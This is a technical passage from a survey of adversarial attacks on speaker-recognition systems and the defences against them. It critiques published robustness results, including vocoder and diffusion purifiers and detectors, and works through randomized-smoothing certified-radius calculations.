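Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which comes from the 2018 paper, deals with steps that have no useful gradient. Write $g$ for the defence and $\hat g$ for a differentiable function that resembles it. The attacker runs the real defence to get its output and the loss, but uses $\hat g$ when carrying the gradient back to the recording:

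$$\nabla_x L(g(x),y)\;\approx\;J_{\hat g}(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(z,y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

$J_{\hat g}$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\hat g$. The most common choice is $\hat g(x)=x$, which makes $J_{\hat g}$ the identity matrix, so the attacker computes the gradient at the defence's output and applies it unchanged to the input. This works well for rounding, because the rounded value follows the original on average, but poorly for a defence whose output differs greatly from its input.

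The remedy for randomness is expectation over transformation (EOT), from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues. The attacker averages the gradient over $R$ independent draws $r_j$ of the defence's randomness:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\bigl[L(g_r(x),y)\bigr]\;\approx\;\frac1R\sum_{j=1}^{R}\nabla_x L\bigl(g_{r_j}(x),y\bigr).$$

The scatter falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt R$. In the example above, averaging 100 draws reduces it from 0.05 to 0.005, and the average then has the right sign about 98% of the time. The computation grows in proportion to $R$, because each step of the attack needs $R$ gradients. Attacking a defence that is both random and non-differentiable requires both methods.

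An evaluator also has to decide how many attempts to allow against a random defence. If a recording gets past the system 20% of the time, a test with one attempt makes the system look fairly safe, but an attacker who can submit the same recording five times gets through with probability $1-0.8^5\approx67\%$.

Neither method guarantees a strong attack, so it is worth doubling $R$ or trying a different $\hat g$, for the same reason that it is worth doubling the number of steps.

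### A vocoder, added noise and an average of 93%

In 2021, Joshi and colleagues compared adversarial training with four purifiers. Their main task was to identify 40 LibriSpeech speakers from 1,283 test recordings, using an x-vector system with a ResNet encoder. They ran twelve attacks: FGSM and BIM, each at five L-infinity budgets from 0.0001 to 0.2, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, and a ready-made perturbation computed on a different model.

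The simplest purifier added Gaussian noise, after the network had been trained further to help it cope with the noise. Defense-GAN and a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds it) both reconstructed the spectrogram. The fourth purifier, a vocoder called Parallel WaveGAN, generated a new waveform from the spectrogram of the old one. Joshi and colleagues attacked the autoencoder and the vocoder in two ways, with BPDA and with exact gradients through the whole pipeline.

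The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is the plain average over all twelve attacks, calculated from the published results.

| Defence | Gradient | Clean | BIM 0.001 | BIM 0.01 | BIM 0.1 | Carlini-Wagner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | exact | 100.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 52.5 |
| Adversarial training (PGD, budgets up to 0.01) | exact | 75.5 | 72.7 | 39.4 | 8.9 | 30.3 | 48.2 |
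| Noise, $\sigma=0.2$ | one draw | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 18.9 | 96.9 | 76.0 |
| Autoencoder | BPDA | 98.9 | 67.2 | 12.7 | 0.9 | 56.1 | 66.6 |
| Autoencoder | exact | 99.4 | 35.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 50.2 | 61.8 |
| Vocoder | BPDA | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 95.7 |
| Vocoder | exact | 97.0 | 36.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 37.5 | 58.7 |
| Noise, then vocoder | BPDA | 95.6 | 94.8 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 93.6 |
| Noise, then vocoder | exact | 95.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 14.4 | 92.8 | 76.4 |

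Defense-GAN, which they could attack only with BPDA, kept 2.8% accuracy under BIM at 0.01 and 60.9% under Carlini-Wagner.

The abstract's main result is an average accuracy of 93% for noise followed by the vocoder, against 52% for the undefended system. The 93% applies only to an attacker who knows the vocoder is there but has to approximate its gradient. With exact gradients, the average is 76.4%, almost the same as for noise alone. Under BIM at a budget of 0.01, the combination was less accurate than noise alone, 86.7% against 97.7%.

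The vocoder without noise shows how badly BPDA can fail. At 0.01, accuracy under BIM was 99.5% with the approximation and 0.8% with the real gradient. More computation didn't make the approximation effective. Joshi and colleagues also ran BIM and PGD for up to 100 steps, with ten restarts for PGD, and report that the vocoder still improved accuracy by more than 97 points. Those runs must have used BPDA, since a much shorter attack with exact gradients had already succeeded on nearly every recording.

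An evaluator could have suspected from the BPDA results alone that the attacks were too weak. Against the vocoder at a budget of 0.2, accuracy was 77.2% under single-step FGSM but 92.3% under multi-step BIM, although a multi-step attack should lower accuracy at least as much as a single-step one. With exact gradients, the results were in the expected order, at 62.3% for FGSM and 0.8% for BIM.

Average accuracy across attacks can mislead even when the gradients are exact. The undefended system averages 52.5% because six of the twelve attacks (FGSM at every budget and the ready-made perturbation) barely work on it, yet BIM cuts its accuracy to 2.2% at a budget of 0.001. Adversarial training averages 48.2%, so by this measure it is worse than no defence, although it raises accuracy under BIM at 0.01 from zero to 39.4%. Adding more weak attacks would raise the undefended average further without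 any change to the system.

Averaging accuracy over budgets adds to the confusion, because the result doesn't correspond to any particular perturbation size. The lowest accuracy across attacks at each budget is more useful. For noise followed by the vocoder, with exact gradients, it is 94.7% at 0.0001, 93.3% at 0.001, 86.7% at 0.01, 14.4% at 0.1 and 3.1% at 0.2. These values would be somewhat lower if a recording counted as correct only when the system classified it correctly under every attack.

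These figures may still be too high, since Chen and colleagues criticise the study for not dealing properly with the randomness of the added noise. Joshi and colleagues call their defence randomized smoothing, but they used a single draw of noise per recording because more draws didn't improve accuracy. A certificate needs a count over many draws, so the 97.7% is only an empirical result. The noise is also very loud. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is 12 dB stronger than speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05.

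Such loud noise does little harm when a network chooses among 40 speakers it was trained on, but it does more harm in verification. On VoxCeleb1, with exact gradients, the undefended system had an EER of 2.20% on clean trials and 48.89% under BIM at 0.0001. The vocoder reduced the EER under that attack to 23.98%, but at 0.001 the EER was 50% with or without it. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the EER at 0.001 to 27.89%, but raised the clean EER to 21.29%, which makes the system hardly usable even without an attacker.

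### SpeakerGuard and the price of randomness

Chen and colleagues tested 22 purifiers: four that act on the samples, three frequency filters, seven speech compressors and eight versions of their own method, feature compression. They first attacked a ten-speaker i-vector system without accounting for the purifiers, then repeated the tests with adaptive attacks.

With noise added at an SNR of 16 dB, the system kept 81.2% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 0.002, compared with 0% for the undefended system. Most of this advantage disappeared once the attacker averaged over the noise. Rounding also became much less effective once the attacker used BPDA.

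Compression gave a more puzzling result, which depended on whether the encoder's bit rate was variable or constant. BPDA with the identity function easily defeated encoders with a variable bit rate. The adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy by 70.1 points for AAC and 59.8 points for MP3, with little extra distortion. The attack could also defeat encoders with a constant bit rate, but only with a perturbation 18 to 20 dB louder.

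Chen and colleagues found that the output of a constant-bit-rate encoder differs much more from its input, partly because the two are not aligned in time. The identity function therefore approximates the encoder poorly, and they suggest aligning the signals or finding a better approximation. Until someone tries this, high accuracy behind a constant-bit-rate encoder shows only that attacks using the identity function failed. The vocoder defence looked just as strong until Joshi and colleagues attacked it using its real gradient.

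By contrast, variable-bit-rate compression and randomised defences hindered FAKEBOB, an attack that only queries the system and relies on its scores, because both make the scores fluctuate. They might give some real protection to a service that hides its model, but the result doesn't carry over to an attacker with a copy of the model.

Feature compression groups the frames of a recording by similarity and replaces each group with its average. The best version uses a fifth as many groups as frames. The grouping starts from randomly chosen frames, so the result varies from run to run. This defence failed against adaptive attacks on its own, but it worked much better when combined with adversarial training.

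For that test, Chen and colleagues used a small convolutional network and 251 speakers. All the attacks in the table knew the defence.

| | Adversarial training | With feature compression |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.67% | 97.81% |
| PGD, 100 steps of $\varepsilon/5$, 50 draws for the random defence | 53.83% | 85.50% |
| PGD, 100 steps, tuned step size and number of draws | 47.0% | 60.62% |
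| Gradient computations per recording, tuned attack | 100 | 27,500 |

The tuned attack used 275 draws per step and a step size of $\varepsilon/20$ against feature compression, and $\varepsilon/40$ against adversarial training alone. It ran on only 1,000 of the 2,887 test recordings, so the rows don't cover exactly the same recordings. Even so, feature compression's advantage shrank from 31.67 points to 13.62 under the tuned attack. Stopping at 50 draws, which many would consider generous, would have made the benefit look more than twice as large.

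The remaining 13.62 points come from a careful test of an attacker who knew everything, so they are far better evidence than the 93% average, but they are still the difference between two upper bounds. Software can differentiate the averages within each group of frames but not the decision about which frames belong together, since a small change usually leaves the grouping the same but can suddenly alter it. The gradient therefore doesn't capture one way a perturbation could do harm, much as with the codebooks in neural codecs. A better approximation of the grouping might lower the 60.62% again.

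The 275-fold rise in model evaluations matters only to some attackers. For an attacker who has to query a service, 27,500 requests would be expensive and easy to notice. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute the draws in parallel on a graphics card. True robust accuracy doesn't depend on how much computation an attack takes, so the rise shouldn't count as robustness in a comparison with a certificate.

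Combining defences did not reliably improve robustness either. Of the six purifiers that Chen and colleagues added to adversarial training, three (average smoothing, median smoothing and downsampling) lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD from 53.83% to about 43% or 44%. No combination protected well against Kenansville, an attack that removes components of the speech signal instead of adding a small perturbation. Accuracy under this attack was 0.03% with adversarial training alone and 39.94% when feature compression was added. However, Kenansville's changes to the signal far exceed the usual norm budgets, with an average SNR of about 9 dB on the i-vector system.

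### Learned noise in 2026

By July 2026, purification for speaker verification had moved to diffusion models, and Bai and colleagues tested which part of these purifiers provides the defence. AudioPure, an existing purifier, adds Gaussian noise to the recording and then removes it with a diffusion network. They attacked ECAPA-TDNN with 50 steps of MI-FGSM, which raised its EER from 1.25% to 69.35%. AudioPure reduced this to 3.85%. Adding the noise without removing it gave 4.05%, so the computationally intensive denoising network lowered the EER by only a further 0.20 percentage points.

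They then trained a network to predict more useful noise. Their purifier, PnP-Diff, mixes the recording with a combination of predicted and random noise:

$$\hat x=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\Bigl(\lambda\,\frac{u(x)}{\lVert u(x)\rVert_2}+\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\,n\Bigr).$$

Here $u(x)$ is the network's output, $n$ is Gaussian noise, $\lambda=0.7$ sets the balance between them, and $\bar\alpha_t$ comes from the usual diffusion schedule. The network is trained to produce outputs whose embeddings are close to the clean recording's, whether or not the input was attacked. PnP-Gaussian adds the predicted mixture to the recording.

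The table gives EERs in per cent. The unaware attacker computed the perturbation using only the verification model, while the aware attacker also computed gradients through the purifier.

| Purifier | No attack | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.01$ | 2.95 | 3.80 | 41.60 |
| AudioPure | 2.90 | 3.85 | 10.40 |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30 | 6.70 | 53.30 |
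| PnP-Diff, one step | 1.75 | 4.45 | 11.15 |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.35 |

Plain noise gives the lowest EER in the table when the attacker doesn't know about the defence, but it is one of the two worst purifiers when the attacker does. The results for the unaware attacker mainly show that perturbations computed on the undefended model are fragile, so they are useless for choosing a defence. PnP-Diff does have two clear benefits: it harms clean verification less than the other purifiers in the table, and it runs in only 1.4% of the recording's duration.

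The aware column is much more informative, but one result is surprising. AudioPure's noise is about as strong as the plain Gaussian noise, and its denoising network made little difference against the unaware attacker. Against the aware attacker, however, adding that network apparently cuts the EER from 41.60% to 10.40%. The network may be removing harmful perturbations, making the gradient harder to follow, or both.

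A transfer test, in which the evaluator runs the perturbations computed against plain noise through AudioPure and PnP-Diff, would help to decide. If the EER rose above 10.40% or 11.15%, the aware attack on those purifiers was too weak. Bai and colleagues don't report this test, and their description of the aware attack doesn't mention averaging over the noise. MI-FGSM's momentum does some averaging, because it sums gradients from steps with different noise draws. But 50 steps provide far fewer gradients than the 27,500 in SpeakerGuard, and were too few even for the undefended model.

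So the figures around 10% show that one attack, by an attacker with full knowledge of the purifier, did limited damage. They are neither worst-case results nor false acceptance rates at a fixed threshold. Bai and colleagues also tested three neural codecs, but only against attackers who didn't know about them. The best codec reduced the EER under 50-step MI-FGSM to 8.65%, but this is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

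### Detectors and the genuine speech they refuse

A detector lets the system refuse to process a recording, as well as accept or reject the speaker. An impersonator has to pass both the detector and the verification threshold, so adding a detector can't increase false acceptances. It can't reduce false rejections either, because a genuine speaker whom the detector refuses is also shut out. For this reason, Joshi and colleagues describe detection as a form of denial of service. An attacker who wants to lock a user out may only need to trigger the detector.

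Counting detected attacks as successes for the defence is reasonable for impersonation but not for evasion. It also makes accuracy easy to inflate, since a detector that refuses every recording stops every attack. Researchers therefore usually fix the share of genuine recordings that the detector refuses, often at 1%, and report how many attacks it catches at that setting.

The mask diffusion detector, which several of the same researchers presented in *MDD* (2025), hides parts of the mel spectrogram and uses a diffusion model to fill them in. Bai and colleagues report that it caught 94.10% of attacked recordings at a false alarm rate of 1%. They also used their own purifier, PnP-Diff, as a detector, scoring each recording before and after purification and flagging it if the score changed too much. This caught 96.60%, and using plain Gaussian noise instead of PnP-Diff caught 94.55%. The mask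 diffusion detector is much worse than PnP-Diff as a purifier, with an EER of 18.00% on its reconstructed speech against 3.55%.

All these detection rates come from a 50-step PGD attack on the verification model alone. The attacker didn't try to avoid detection, so the rates measure how well the detectors catch an attacker who doesn't know about them.

An attacker who does know can include the detector in the loss. For a detector that compares the score $S$ before and after a purifier $P$ and allows a change of up to $\tau$, the attacker could minimise

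$$\max\{\theta-S(x+\delta)+\kappa,\,0\}+c\,\max\bigl\{|S(x+\delta)-S(P(x+\delta))|-\tau,\,0\bigr\},$$

averaging over the randomness of $P$. The first term gets the recording accepted and the second keeps the alarm quiet. Bai and colleagues' aware attack optimised only the purified score, yet its perturbations against one-step PnP-Diff also raised the EER of the bare model to 14.60%. Some of them evidently influenced both scores, which is what an attacker would need to get past this detector.

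The detector's 1% false alarm rate adds to the system's ordinary errors. If verification falsely rejects 1.25% of genuine attempts and the two kinds of error are independent, the combined system rejects $1-0.99\times0.9875\approx2.2\%$ of genuine attempts, almost twice as many as verification alone. The evaluator should count these extra rejections against the defence by reporting false rejections for the whole system, with the detector switched on and both thresholds fixed in advance.

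When attacks are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber real ones. If one in 1,000 attempts is an attack, 100,000 attempts include 100 attacks and 99,900 genuine recordings. A detector with a 96.6% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches about 97 of the attacks and rejects 999 genuine recordings, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real. Operators may then make the detector less sensitive, in which case the published detection rate no longer applies.

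## Computing a certified radius for speaker identification

Attacks can only lower the upper bound on true robust accuracy. Raising the lower bound takes a certificate for each recording.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that exact verification methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Methods that need less computation bound how fast the network's output can change, but they tend to give very loose bounds on large networks or to work only for certain architectures. Randomized smoothing avoids these problems by certifying the average of the network's output over noisy copies of the recording. It needs almost no assumptions about the network, so the front end, encoder and pooling can stay unchanged.

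The worked examples below are original calculations and don't come from the papers.

### How averaging limits the effect of a perturbation

Let $h$ be any function that assigns each recording a number between 0 and 1. It could be 1 when the model names a certain speaker and 0 otherwise. Its smoothed version is

$$H(x)=\mathbb{E}\,[h(x+\sigma u)],$$

where $u$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every sample and $\sigma$ sets the noise level.

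$H$ can't jump from 0 to 1 between two nearly identical recordings, even if $h$ does, because $H$ averages $h$ over noisy copies of $x$, and a small perturbation shifts the distribution of those copies only slightly. With $\sigma=0.01$, the noise added to a three-second clip has an L2 norm of about 2.2. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.001 shifts the centre of the distribution by a tenth of $\sigma$. The old and new distributions overlap by 96%, so $H$ changes by at most 0.04 for any $h$. The length of the recording doesn't affect this calculation, because the perturbation shifts the distribution in only one direction, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every direction.

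The exact version of this argument uses $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line: $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.841)\approx1$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.999)\approx3.1$. The lemma behind all the certificates below is

$$\bigl|\Phi^{-1}(H(x+\delta))-\Phi^{-1}(H(x))\bigr|\;\le\;\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}.$$

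The function $\Phi^{-1}(H)$ is $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz, so it changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of perturbation. Cohen and colleagues credit this general form to two papers published after theirs first circulated, including *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019).

The proof is short. Pick a direction $v$ of length 1 and write $Z=\langle u,v\rangle$ for the noise in that direction, which is a standard normal variable. Differentiating the Gaussian density gives the slope of $H$ in that direction:

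$$\langle\nabla H(x),v\rangle=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\,[h(x+\sigma u)\,Z].$$

Suppose $H(x)=p$, so $h$ averages $p$ over the cloud. Since $h$ can't exceed 1, the slope is steepest when $h$ equals 1 wherever $Z$ is largest and 0 everywhere else. For the average to be $p$, $h$ must switch from 0 to 1 at $Z=-\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The expectation is then $n(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, where $n(z)=e^{-z^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ is the normal density, so the slope of $H$ is at most $n(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$. The slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ at $p$ is $1/n(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, so the two densities cancel and the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(H)$ is at most $1/\sigma$.

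### A radius from votes

Cohen and colleagues smooth a classifier by letting it vote. The base model classifies many noisy copies of the recording, and the smoothed model returns the most frequent answer. Let $p_A$ be the share of votes for the winner and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up, both over infinitely many copies. The decision stays the same for every perturbation smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr).$$

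This follows from applying the lemma to each speaker's share of the vote. A perturbation of norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma$ and raises $\Phi^{-1}$ of any rival's share by at most the same amount. The winner stays ahead as long as the two changes add up to less than the original gap. With $p_A=0.90$ and $p_B=0.05$, the radius is $1.46\sigma$.

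Often the evaluator estimates only $p_A$ and assumes the worst case, in which all the remaining votes go to one rival. Then $p_B=1-p_A$ and the radius simplifies to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, or $1.28\sigma$ in the example. This formula applies only when the winner has more than half of the votes.

The radius is also the largest provable from the vote shares alone. Cohen and colleagues show that for any larger perturbation, there is a base model with the same vote shares whose smoothed decision changes. This worst-case model splits the space of recordings with a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. A real speaker network won't usually have such a boundary, so its smoothed version may be more robust than the certificate guarantees.

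No one can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator runs $N$ noisy copies and computes a lower confidence bound that is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$. This puts a cap on the radius. If the true share were $p$, all $N$ votes would agree with probability $p^N$, so even a unanimous vote rules out only those values of $p$ for which $p^N<\alpha$. With $N=100{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.001$, the lower bound is

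$$\underline{p_A}=0.001^{1/100{,}000}\approx0.99993,\qquad R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.99993)\approx3.81\,\sigma.$$

At $\sigma=0.01$ the cap is about 0.038. If the vote shares were known exactly, there would be no cap, because the radius grows without limit as $p_A$ approaches 1. More sampling raises the cap slowly. A million unanimous votes give $4.35\sigma$, which is only 14% higher for ten times the computation.

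A larger $\sigma$ raises the cap on the radius in proportion, but it also makes the copies noisier. The base model then makes more mistakes on them, which lowers $p_A$ or changes the winner. The evaluator therefore chooses $\sigma$ to balance accuracy against the size of the radius.

### A radius from the averaged embedding

Korzh and colleagues average the embeddings instead of the decisions. Their smoothed model is

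$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+\sigma u)],$$

and it names the speaker whose enrolment vector is closest to $g(x)$. Each individual embedding has length 1, but $g(x)$ is usually shorter, because embeddings that point in different directions partly cancel out.

Let $c_1$ be the closest enrolment vector and $c_2$ the second closest. Korzh and colleagues define

$$\phi=\frac12+\frac{\langle g(x),\,c_1-c_2\rangle}{2\,\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert_2}$$

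and state as their Theorem 1 that the decision cannot change within the radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\phi).$$

The derivation uses the unit vector $e=(c_1-c_2)/\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert_2$, which points from the rival to the winner. Every embedding $f(x)$ also has length 1, so $\langle f(x),e\rangle$ lies between −1 and 1, and $h(x)=\frac12+\frac12\langle f(x),e\rangle$ lies between 0 and 1. The smoothed version of $h$ is $\phi$, so the lemma applies to $\phi$.

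Because $c_1$ and $c_2$ have the same length, $g(x)$ is closer to $c_1$ than to $c_2$ exactly when $\langle g(x),c_1-c_2\rangle>0$. This is equivalent to $\phi>\frac12$, or $\Phi^{-1}(\phi)>0$. A perturbation $\delta$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(\phi)$ by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma$, so $\delta$ must have norm at least $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\phi)$ to bring this value down to zero.

Suppose that the smoothed embedding lies exactly on its enrolment vector, $g(x)=c_1$, and that the rival's vector is orthogonal to it. Then $\langle g(x),c_1-c_2\rangle=1$ and $\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert_2=\sqrt2$, which gives

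$$\phi=\frac12+\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\approx0.854,\qquad R\approx1.05\,\sigma.$$

At $\sigma=0.01$ the radius is 0.0105. This example is quite favourable because it assumes that every noisy copy has the same embedding. If the noise scattered the embeddings so that $g(x)=0.6\,c_1$, $\phi$ would fall to 0.712 and the radius to $0.56\sigma$. The radius also shrinks when the rival sounds more like the speaker. With $g(x)=c_1$ and a cosine of 0.5 between the two enrolment vectors, it is $0.67\sigma$.

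The embedding-based radius can be much smaller than the vote-based one on the same recording. Suppose there is only one rival and every noisy copy has $\langle f,e\rangle=0.3$. The base model then picks the right speaker every time, and 100,000 votes give a certified radius of $3.81\sigma$. In Theorem 1, $\phi=0.65$, which gives a radius of $0.39\sigma$, about a tenth as large. The radii differ because $\phi$ depends on the margin by which the speaker wins on each copy, which voting ignores. Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing over class probabilities gives larger radii.

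They prefer their method for embedding models because it doesn't require class probabilities. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, similarly argue that ordinary smoothing is difficult to apply to classifiers that compare distances. This argument seems weak for speaker identification. Once users have enrolled, a system that picks the closest enrolment vector is a classifier with $K$ possible answers, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem works for any classifier. The base model can vote for the closest speaker on each noisy copy without class probabilities. A certificate based on $g(x)$ is necessary when the deployed system averages embeddings, because a vote among base-model decisions is a different smoothed model and may give a different answer.

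### The earlier Smoothed Embeddings radius

Pautov and colleagues developed their method for image classifiers that, like a speaker system, compare an embedding with the average embedding of a few examples per class. They bound the movement of $g(x)$ itself. If every embedding has length 1, then

$$\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2\le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2,\qquad L=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\approx\frac{0.80}{\sigma}.$$

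They divide the distance from $g(x)$ to the decision boundary by $L$. The boundary is the set of points equally far from $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the distance to it is

$$\gamma=\frac{\lVert g(x)-c_2\rVert_2^2-\lVert g(x)-c_1\rVert_2^2}{2\,\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert_2},\qquad R_{\text{SE}}=\frac{\gamma}{L}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\gamma .$$

The preprint by Pautov and colleagues has $\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert_2^2$ in the denominator of $\gamma$, and Korzh and colleagues repeat it, but the result can't be the distance to the boundary. For a point at 1 on a line with classes at 0 and 4, the boundary is at 2, so the distance is 1. The formula above gives $(9-1)/(2\times4)=1$, while the squared denominator gives 0.25. The conference version appears to have the unsquared norm.

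The error could matter to anyone who copies the formula into code. When $g(x)=c_1$, the squared version gives $\gamma=\frac12$ and a radius of $0.63\sigma$, whether the rival speaker's enrolment vector is almost identical to $c_1$ or orthogonal to it.

With enrolment vectors of length 1, the correct $\gamma$ equals $\langle g(x),e\rangle$, which is $2\phi-1$. The Smoothed Embeddings radius therefore depends on the same quantity as Theorem 1:

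$$R_{\text{SE}}=\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\,\bigl(\phi-\tfrac12\bigr).$$

This is the tangent to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\phi)$ at $\phi=\frac12$. Because $\Phi^{-1}$ curves upwards above $\frac12$, Theorem 1 gives the larger radius whenever $\phi>\frac12$. The difference arises because Pautov and colleagues use the steepest possible slope everywhere, while the proof of Theorem 1 uses the fact that a smoothed function must flatten as it approaches 1.

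The table compares the two when the smoothed embedding lies exactly on its enrolment vector.

| Cosine between $c_1$ and $c_2$ | $\phi$ | Smoothed Embeddings | Theorem 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.612 | $0.28\sigma$ | $0.28\sigma$ | 1% |
| 0.7 | 0.694 | $0.49\sigma$ | $0.51\sigma$ | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | $0.63\sigma$ | $0.67\sigma$ | 8% |
| 0.3 | 0.796 | $0.74\sigma$ | $0.83\sigma$ | 11% |
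| 0 | 0.854 | $0.89\sigma$ | $1.05\sigma$ | 19% |

Among more than a thousand enrolled speakers, the closest rival is rarely orthogonal, and noise shortens $g(x)$, so most recordings probably fall in the upper rows. That would explain why Korzh and colleagues found only what they call a marginal improvement over Smoothed Embeddings. They also seem to have computed the earlier radius with the unsquared norm, because the squared version would have given larger radii than Theorem 1 for close rivals, and they report an improvement in every scenario.

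### Algorithm 1

The theorem requires the exact $g(x)$, which nobody can compute, and the identity of the two enrolment vectors closest to $g(x)$. Korzh and colleagues handle both with Algorithm 1, which relies on Hoeffding's inequality: if $N$ independent values, whatever their distribution, all lie in an interval of width $w$, their average differs from its expected value by $t$ or more with probability at most $2\exp(-2Nt^2/w^2)$.

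The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the base model on $2N$ noisy copies of the recording. Average the first $N$ embeddings into $\hat g_1$ and the other $N$ into $\hat g_2$.
2. For each enrolled speaker $k$, estimate the squared distance from $g(x)$ to $c_k$ as $\langle\hat g_1-c_k,\,\hat g_2-c_k\rangle$, and compute a Hoeffding interval that misses the true distance with probability at most $\alpha$.
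3. Take the three speakers whose intervals have the smallest lower ends. Check that the closest speaker's interval lies entirely below the second's, and the second's entirely below the third's.
4. If either check fails, increase $N$ and start again with new noise. After about 100,000 copies at the default settings, give up and abstain.
5. If both checks succeed, estimate $\phi$ from all $2N$ embeddings, subtract a safety margin, and return $\sigma\Phi^{-1}$ of the result.

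Step 2 follows Pautov and colleagues in using two separate averages. The squared distance from a single average $\hat g$ to $c_k$ would be slightly too large in expectation, because it would include the noise remaining in $\hat g$. With two independent averages, this noise cancels in expectation.

The safety margin in step 5 gives the lower bound

$$\hat\phi=\tilde\phi-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{4N}},$$

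where $\tilde\phi$ is the estimate. With 100,000 copies in total and $\alpha=0.001$, the margin is 0.0062. In the orthogonal example it lowers $\phi$ from 0.854 to 0.847 and the radius from $1.05\sigma$ to about $1.03\sigma$. Unlike with votes, then, sampling costs little here, and the radius depends mostly on the arrangement of the vectors.

Abstaining is a bigger problem, because a recording without a radius counts as uncertified even if the smoothed model recognises it correctly. With $N=50{,}000$ copies in each average, Pautov and colleagues' interval formula gives a half-width of about 0.037 for a squared distance. Two intervals are therefore disjoint only if the speakers' scores $\langle g(x),c_k\rangle$ differ by more than about 0.037. Among 1,118 enrolled speakers, it can't be unusual for the second- and third-closest to have scores closer together than that. Algorithm 1 then abstains,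 no matter how far the true speaker is ahead of both.

The computation takes about 30 seconds per recording for the Pyannote model and 120 seconds for ECAPA-TDNN. In the first version of their paper, Korzh and colleagues also report about 4,300 seconds for models from the Wespeaker toolkit, which didn't process recordings in batches.

### The error probability at the default settings

The probability that Algorithm 1 issues a false certificate depends on the number of enrolled speakers. Korzh and colleagues reason that all $K$ distance intervals must contain the true distances, and the lower bound on $\phi$ must hold too. They give the resulting error probability as

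$$q=1-(1-\alpha)^{K+1}.$$

The paper's default settings are $\alpha=0.001$ and $K=1118$, which give $q\approx67\%$. With only the 118 test speakers enrolled, $q$ is 11%, and with the largest set of more than 7,000 speakers it is 99.9%. The paper doesn't calculate these values, so a reader who sees $\alpha=0.001$ could easily assume that each certificate has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

The formula is also slightly optimistic because multiplying the probabilities assumes that the intervals fail independently, although they are all computed from the same noisy copies. Adding the $K+1$ error probabilities avoids that assumption, but at the defaults they sum to 1.12, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. Pautov and colleagues had already given $\alpha+K\alpha-K\alpha^2$ for their own method, which is only 2.1% with $\alpha=0.001$ and 20 classes, as in two of their image test sets.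 The same $\alpha$ is far too large for a thousand speakers.

The actual rate of sampling errors in the published certificates is probably very low, not 67%. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution, and real embeddings vary much less. Even in that worst case, the margin of 0.0062 is almost four times the standard error of $\tilde\phi$. An interval can also fail to contain the true distance without affecting which speakers come first and second. However, a certificate is supposed to come with a proven error rate.

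To keep the total error at or below 0.001, the evaluator can divide 0.001 by $K+1=1119$ and use $\alpha\approx9\times10^{-7}$. This changes the margin little, because the margin depends on $\alpha$ only through its logarithm.

| | $\alpha=0.001$ | $\alpha=9\times10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability per recording, by addition | no guarantee | 0.1% |
| Safety margin on $\phi$ | 0.0062 | 0.0085 |
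| Radius in the orthogonal example | $1.03\sigma$ | $1.02\sigma$ |
| Copies needed for a margin of 0.0062 | 100,000 | about 192,000 |

The evaluator can either accept a radius about 1% smaller or nearly double the number of samples. The distance intervals also become about a third wider, which would cause more abstentions. Korzh and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 and found little effect on their results, which is consistent with this calculation.

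Step 4 can also raise the probability of error above $\alpha$. Each time the algorithm increases $N$ and checks again, the new intervals may fail to contain the true values, but the formula for $q$ accounts for only one check. If the algorithm could check up to 50 times, the evaluator would need to divide $\alpha$ by another 50. Fixing $N$ in advance avoids the problem.

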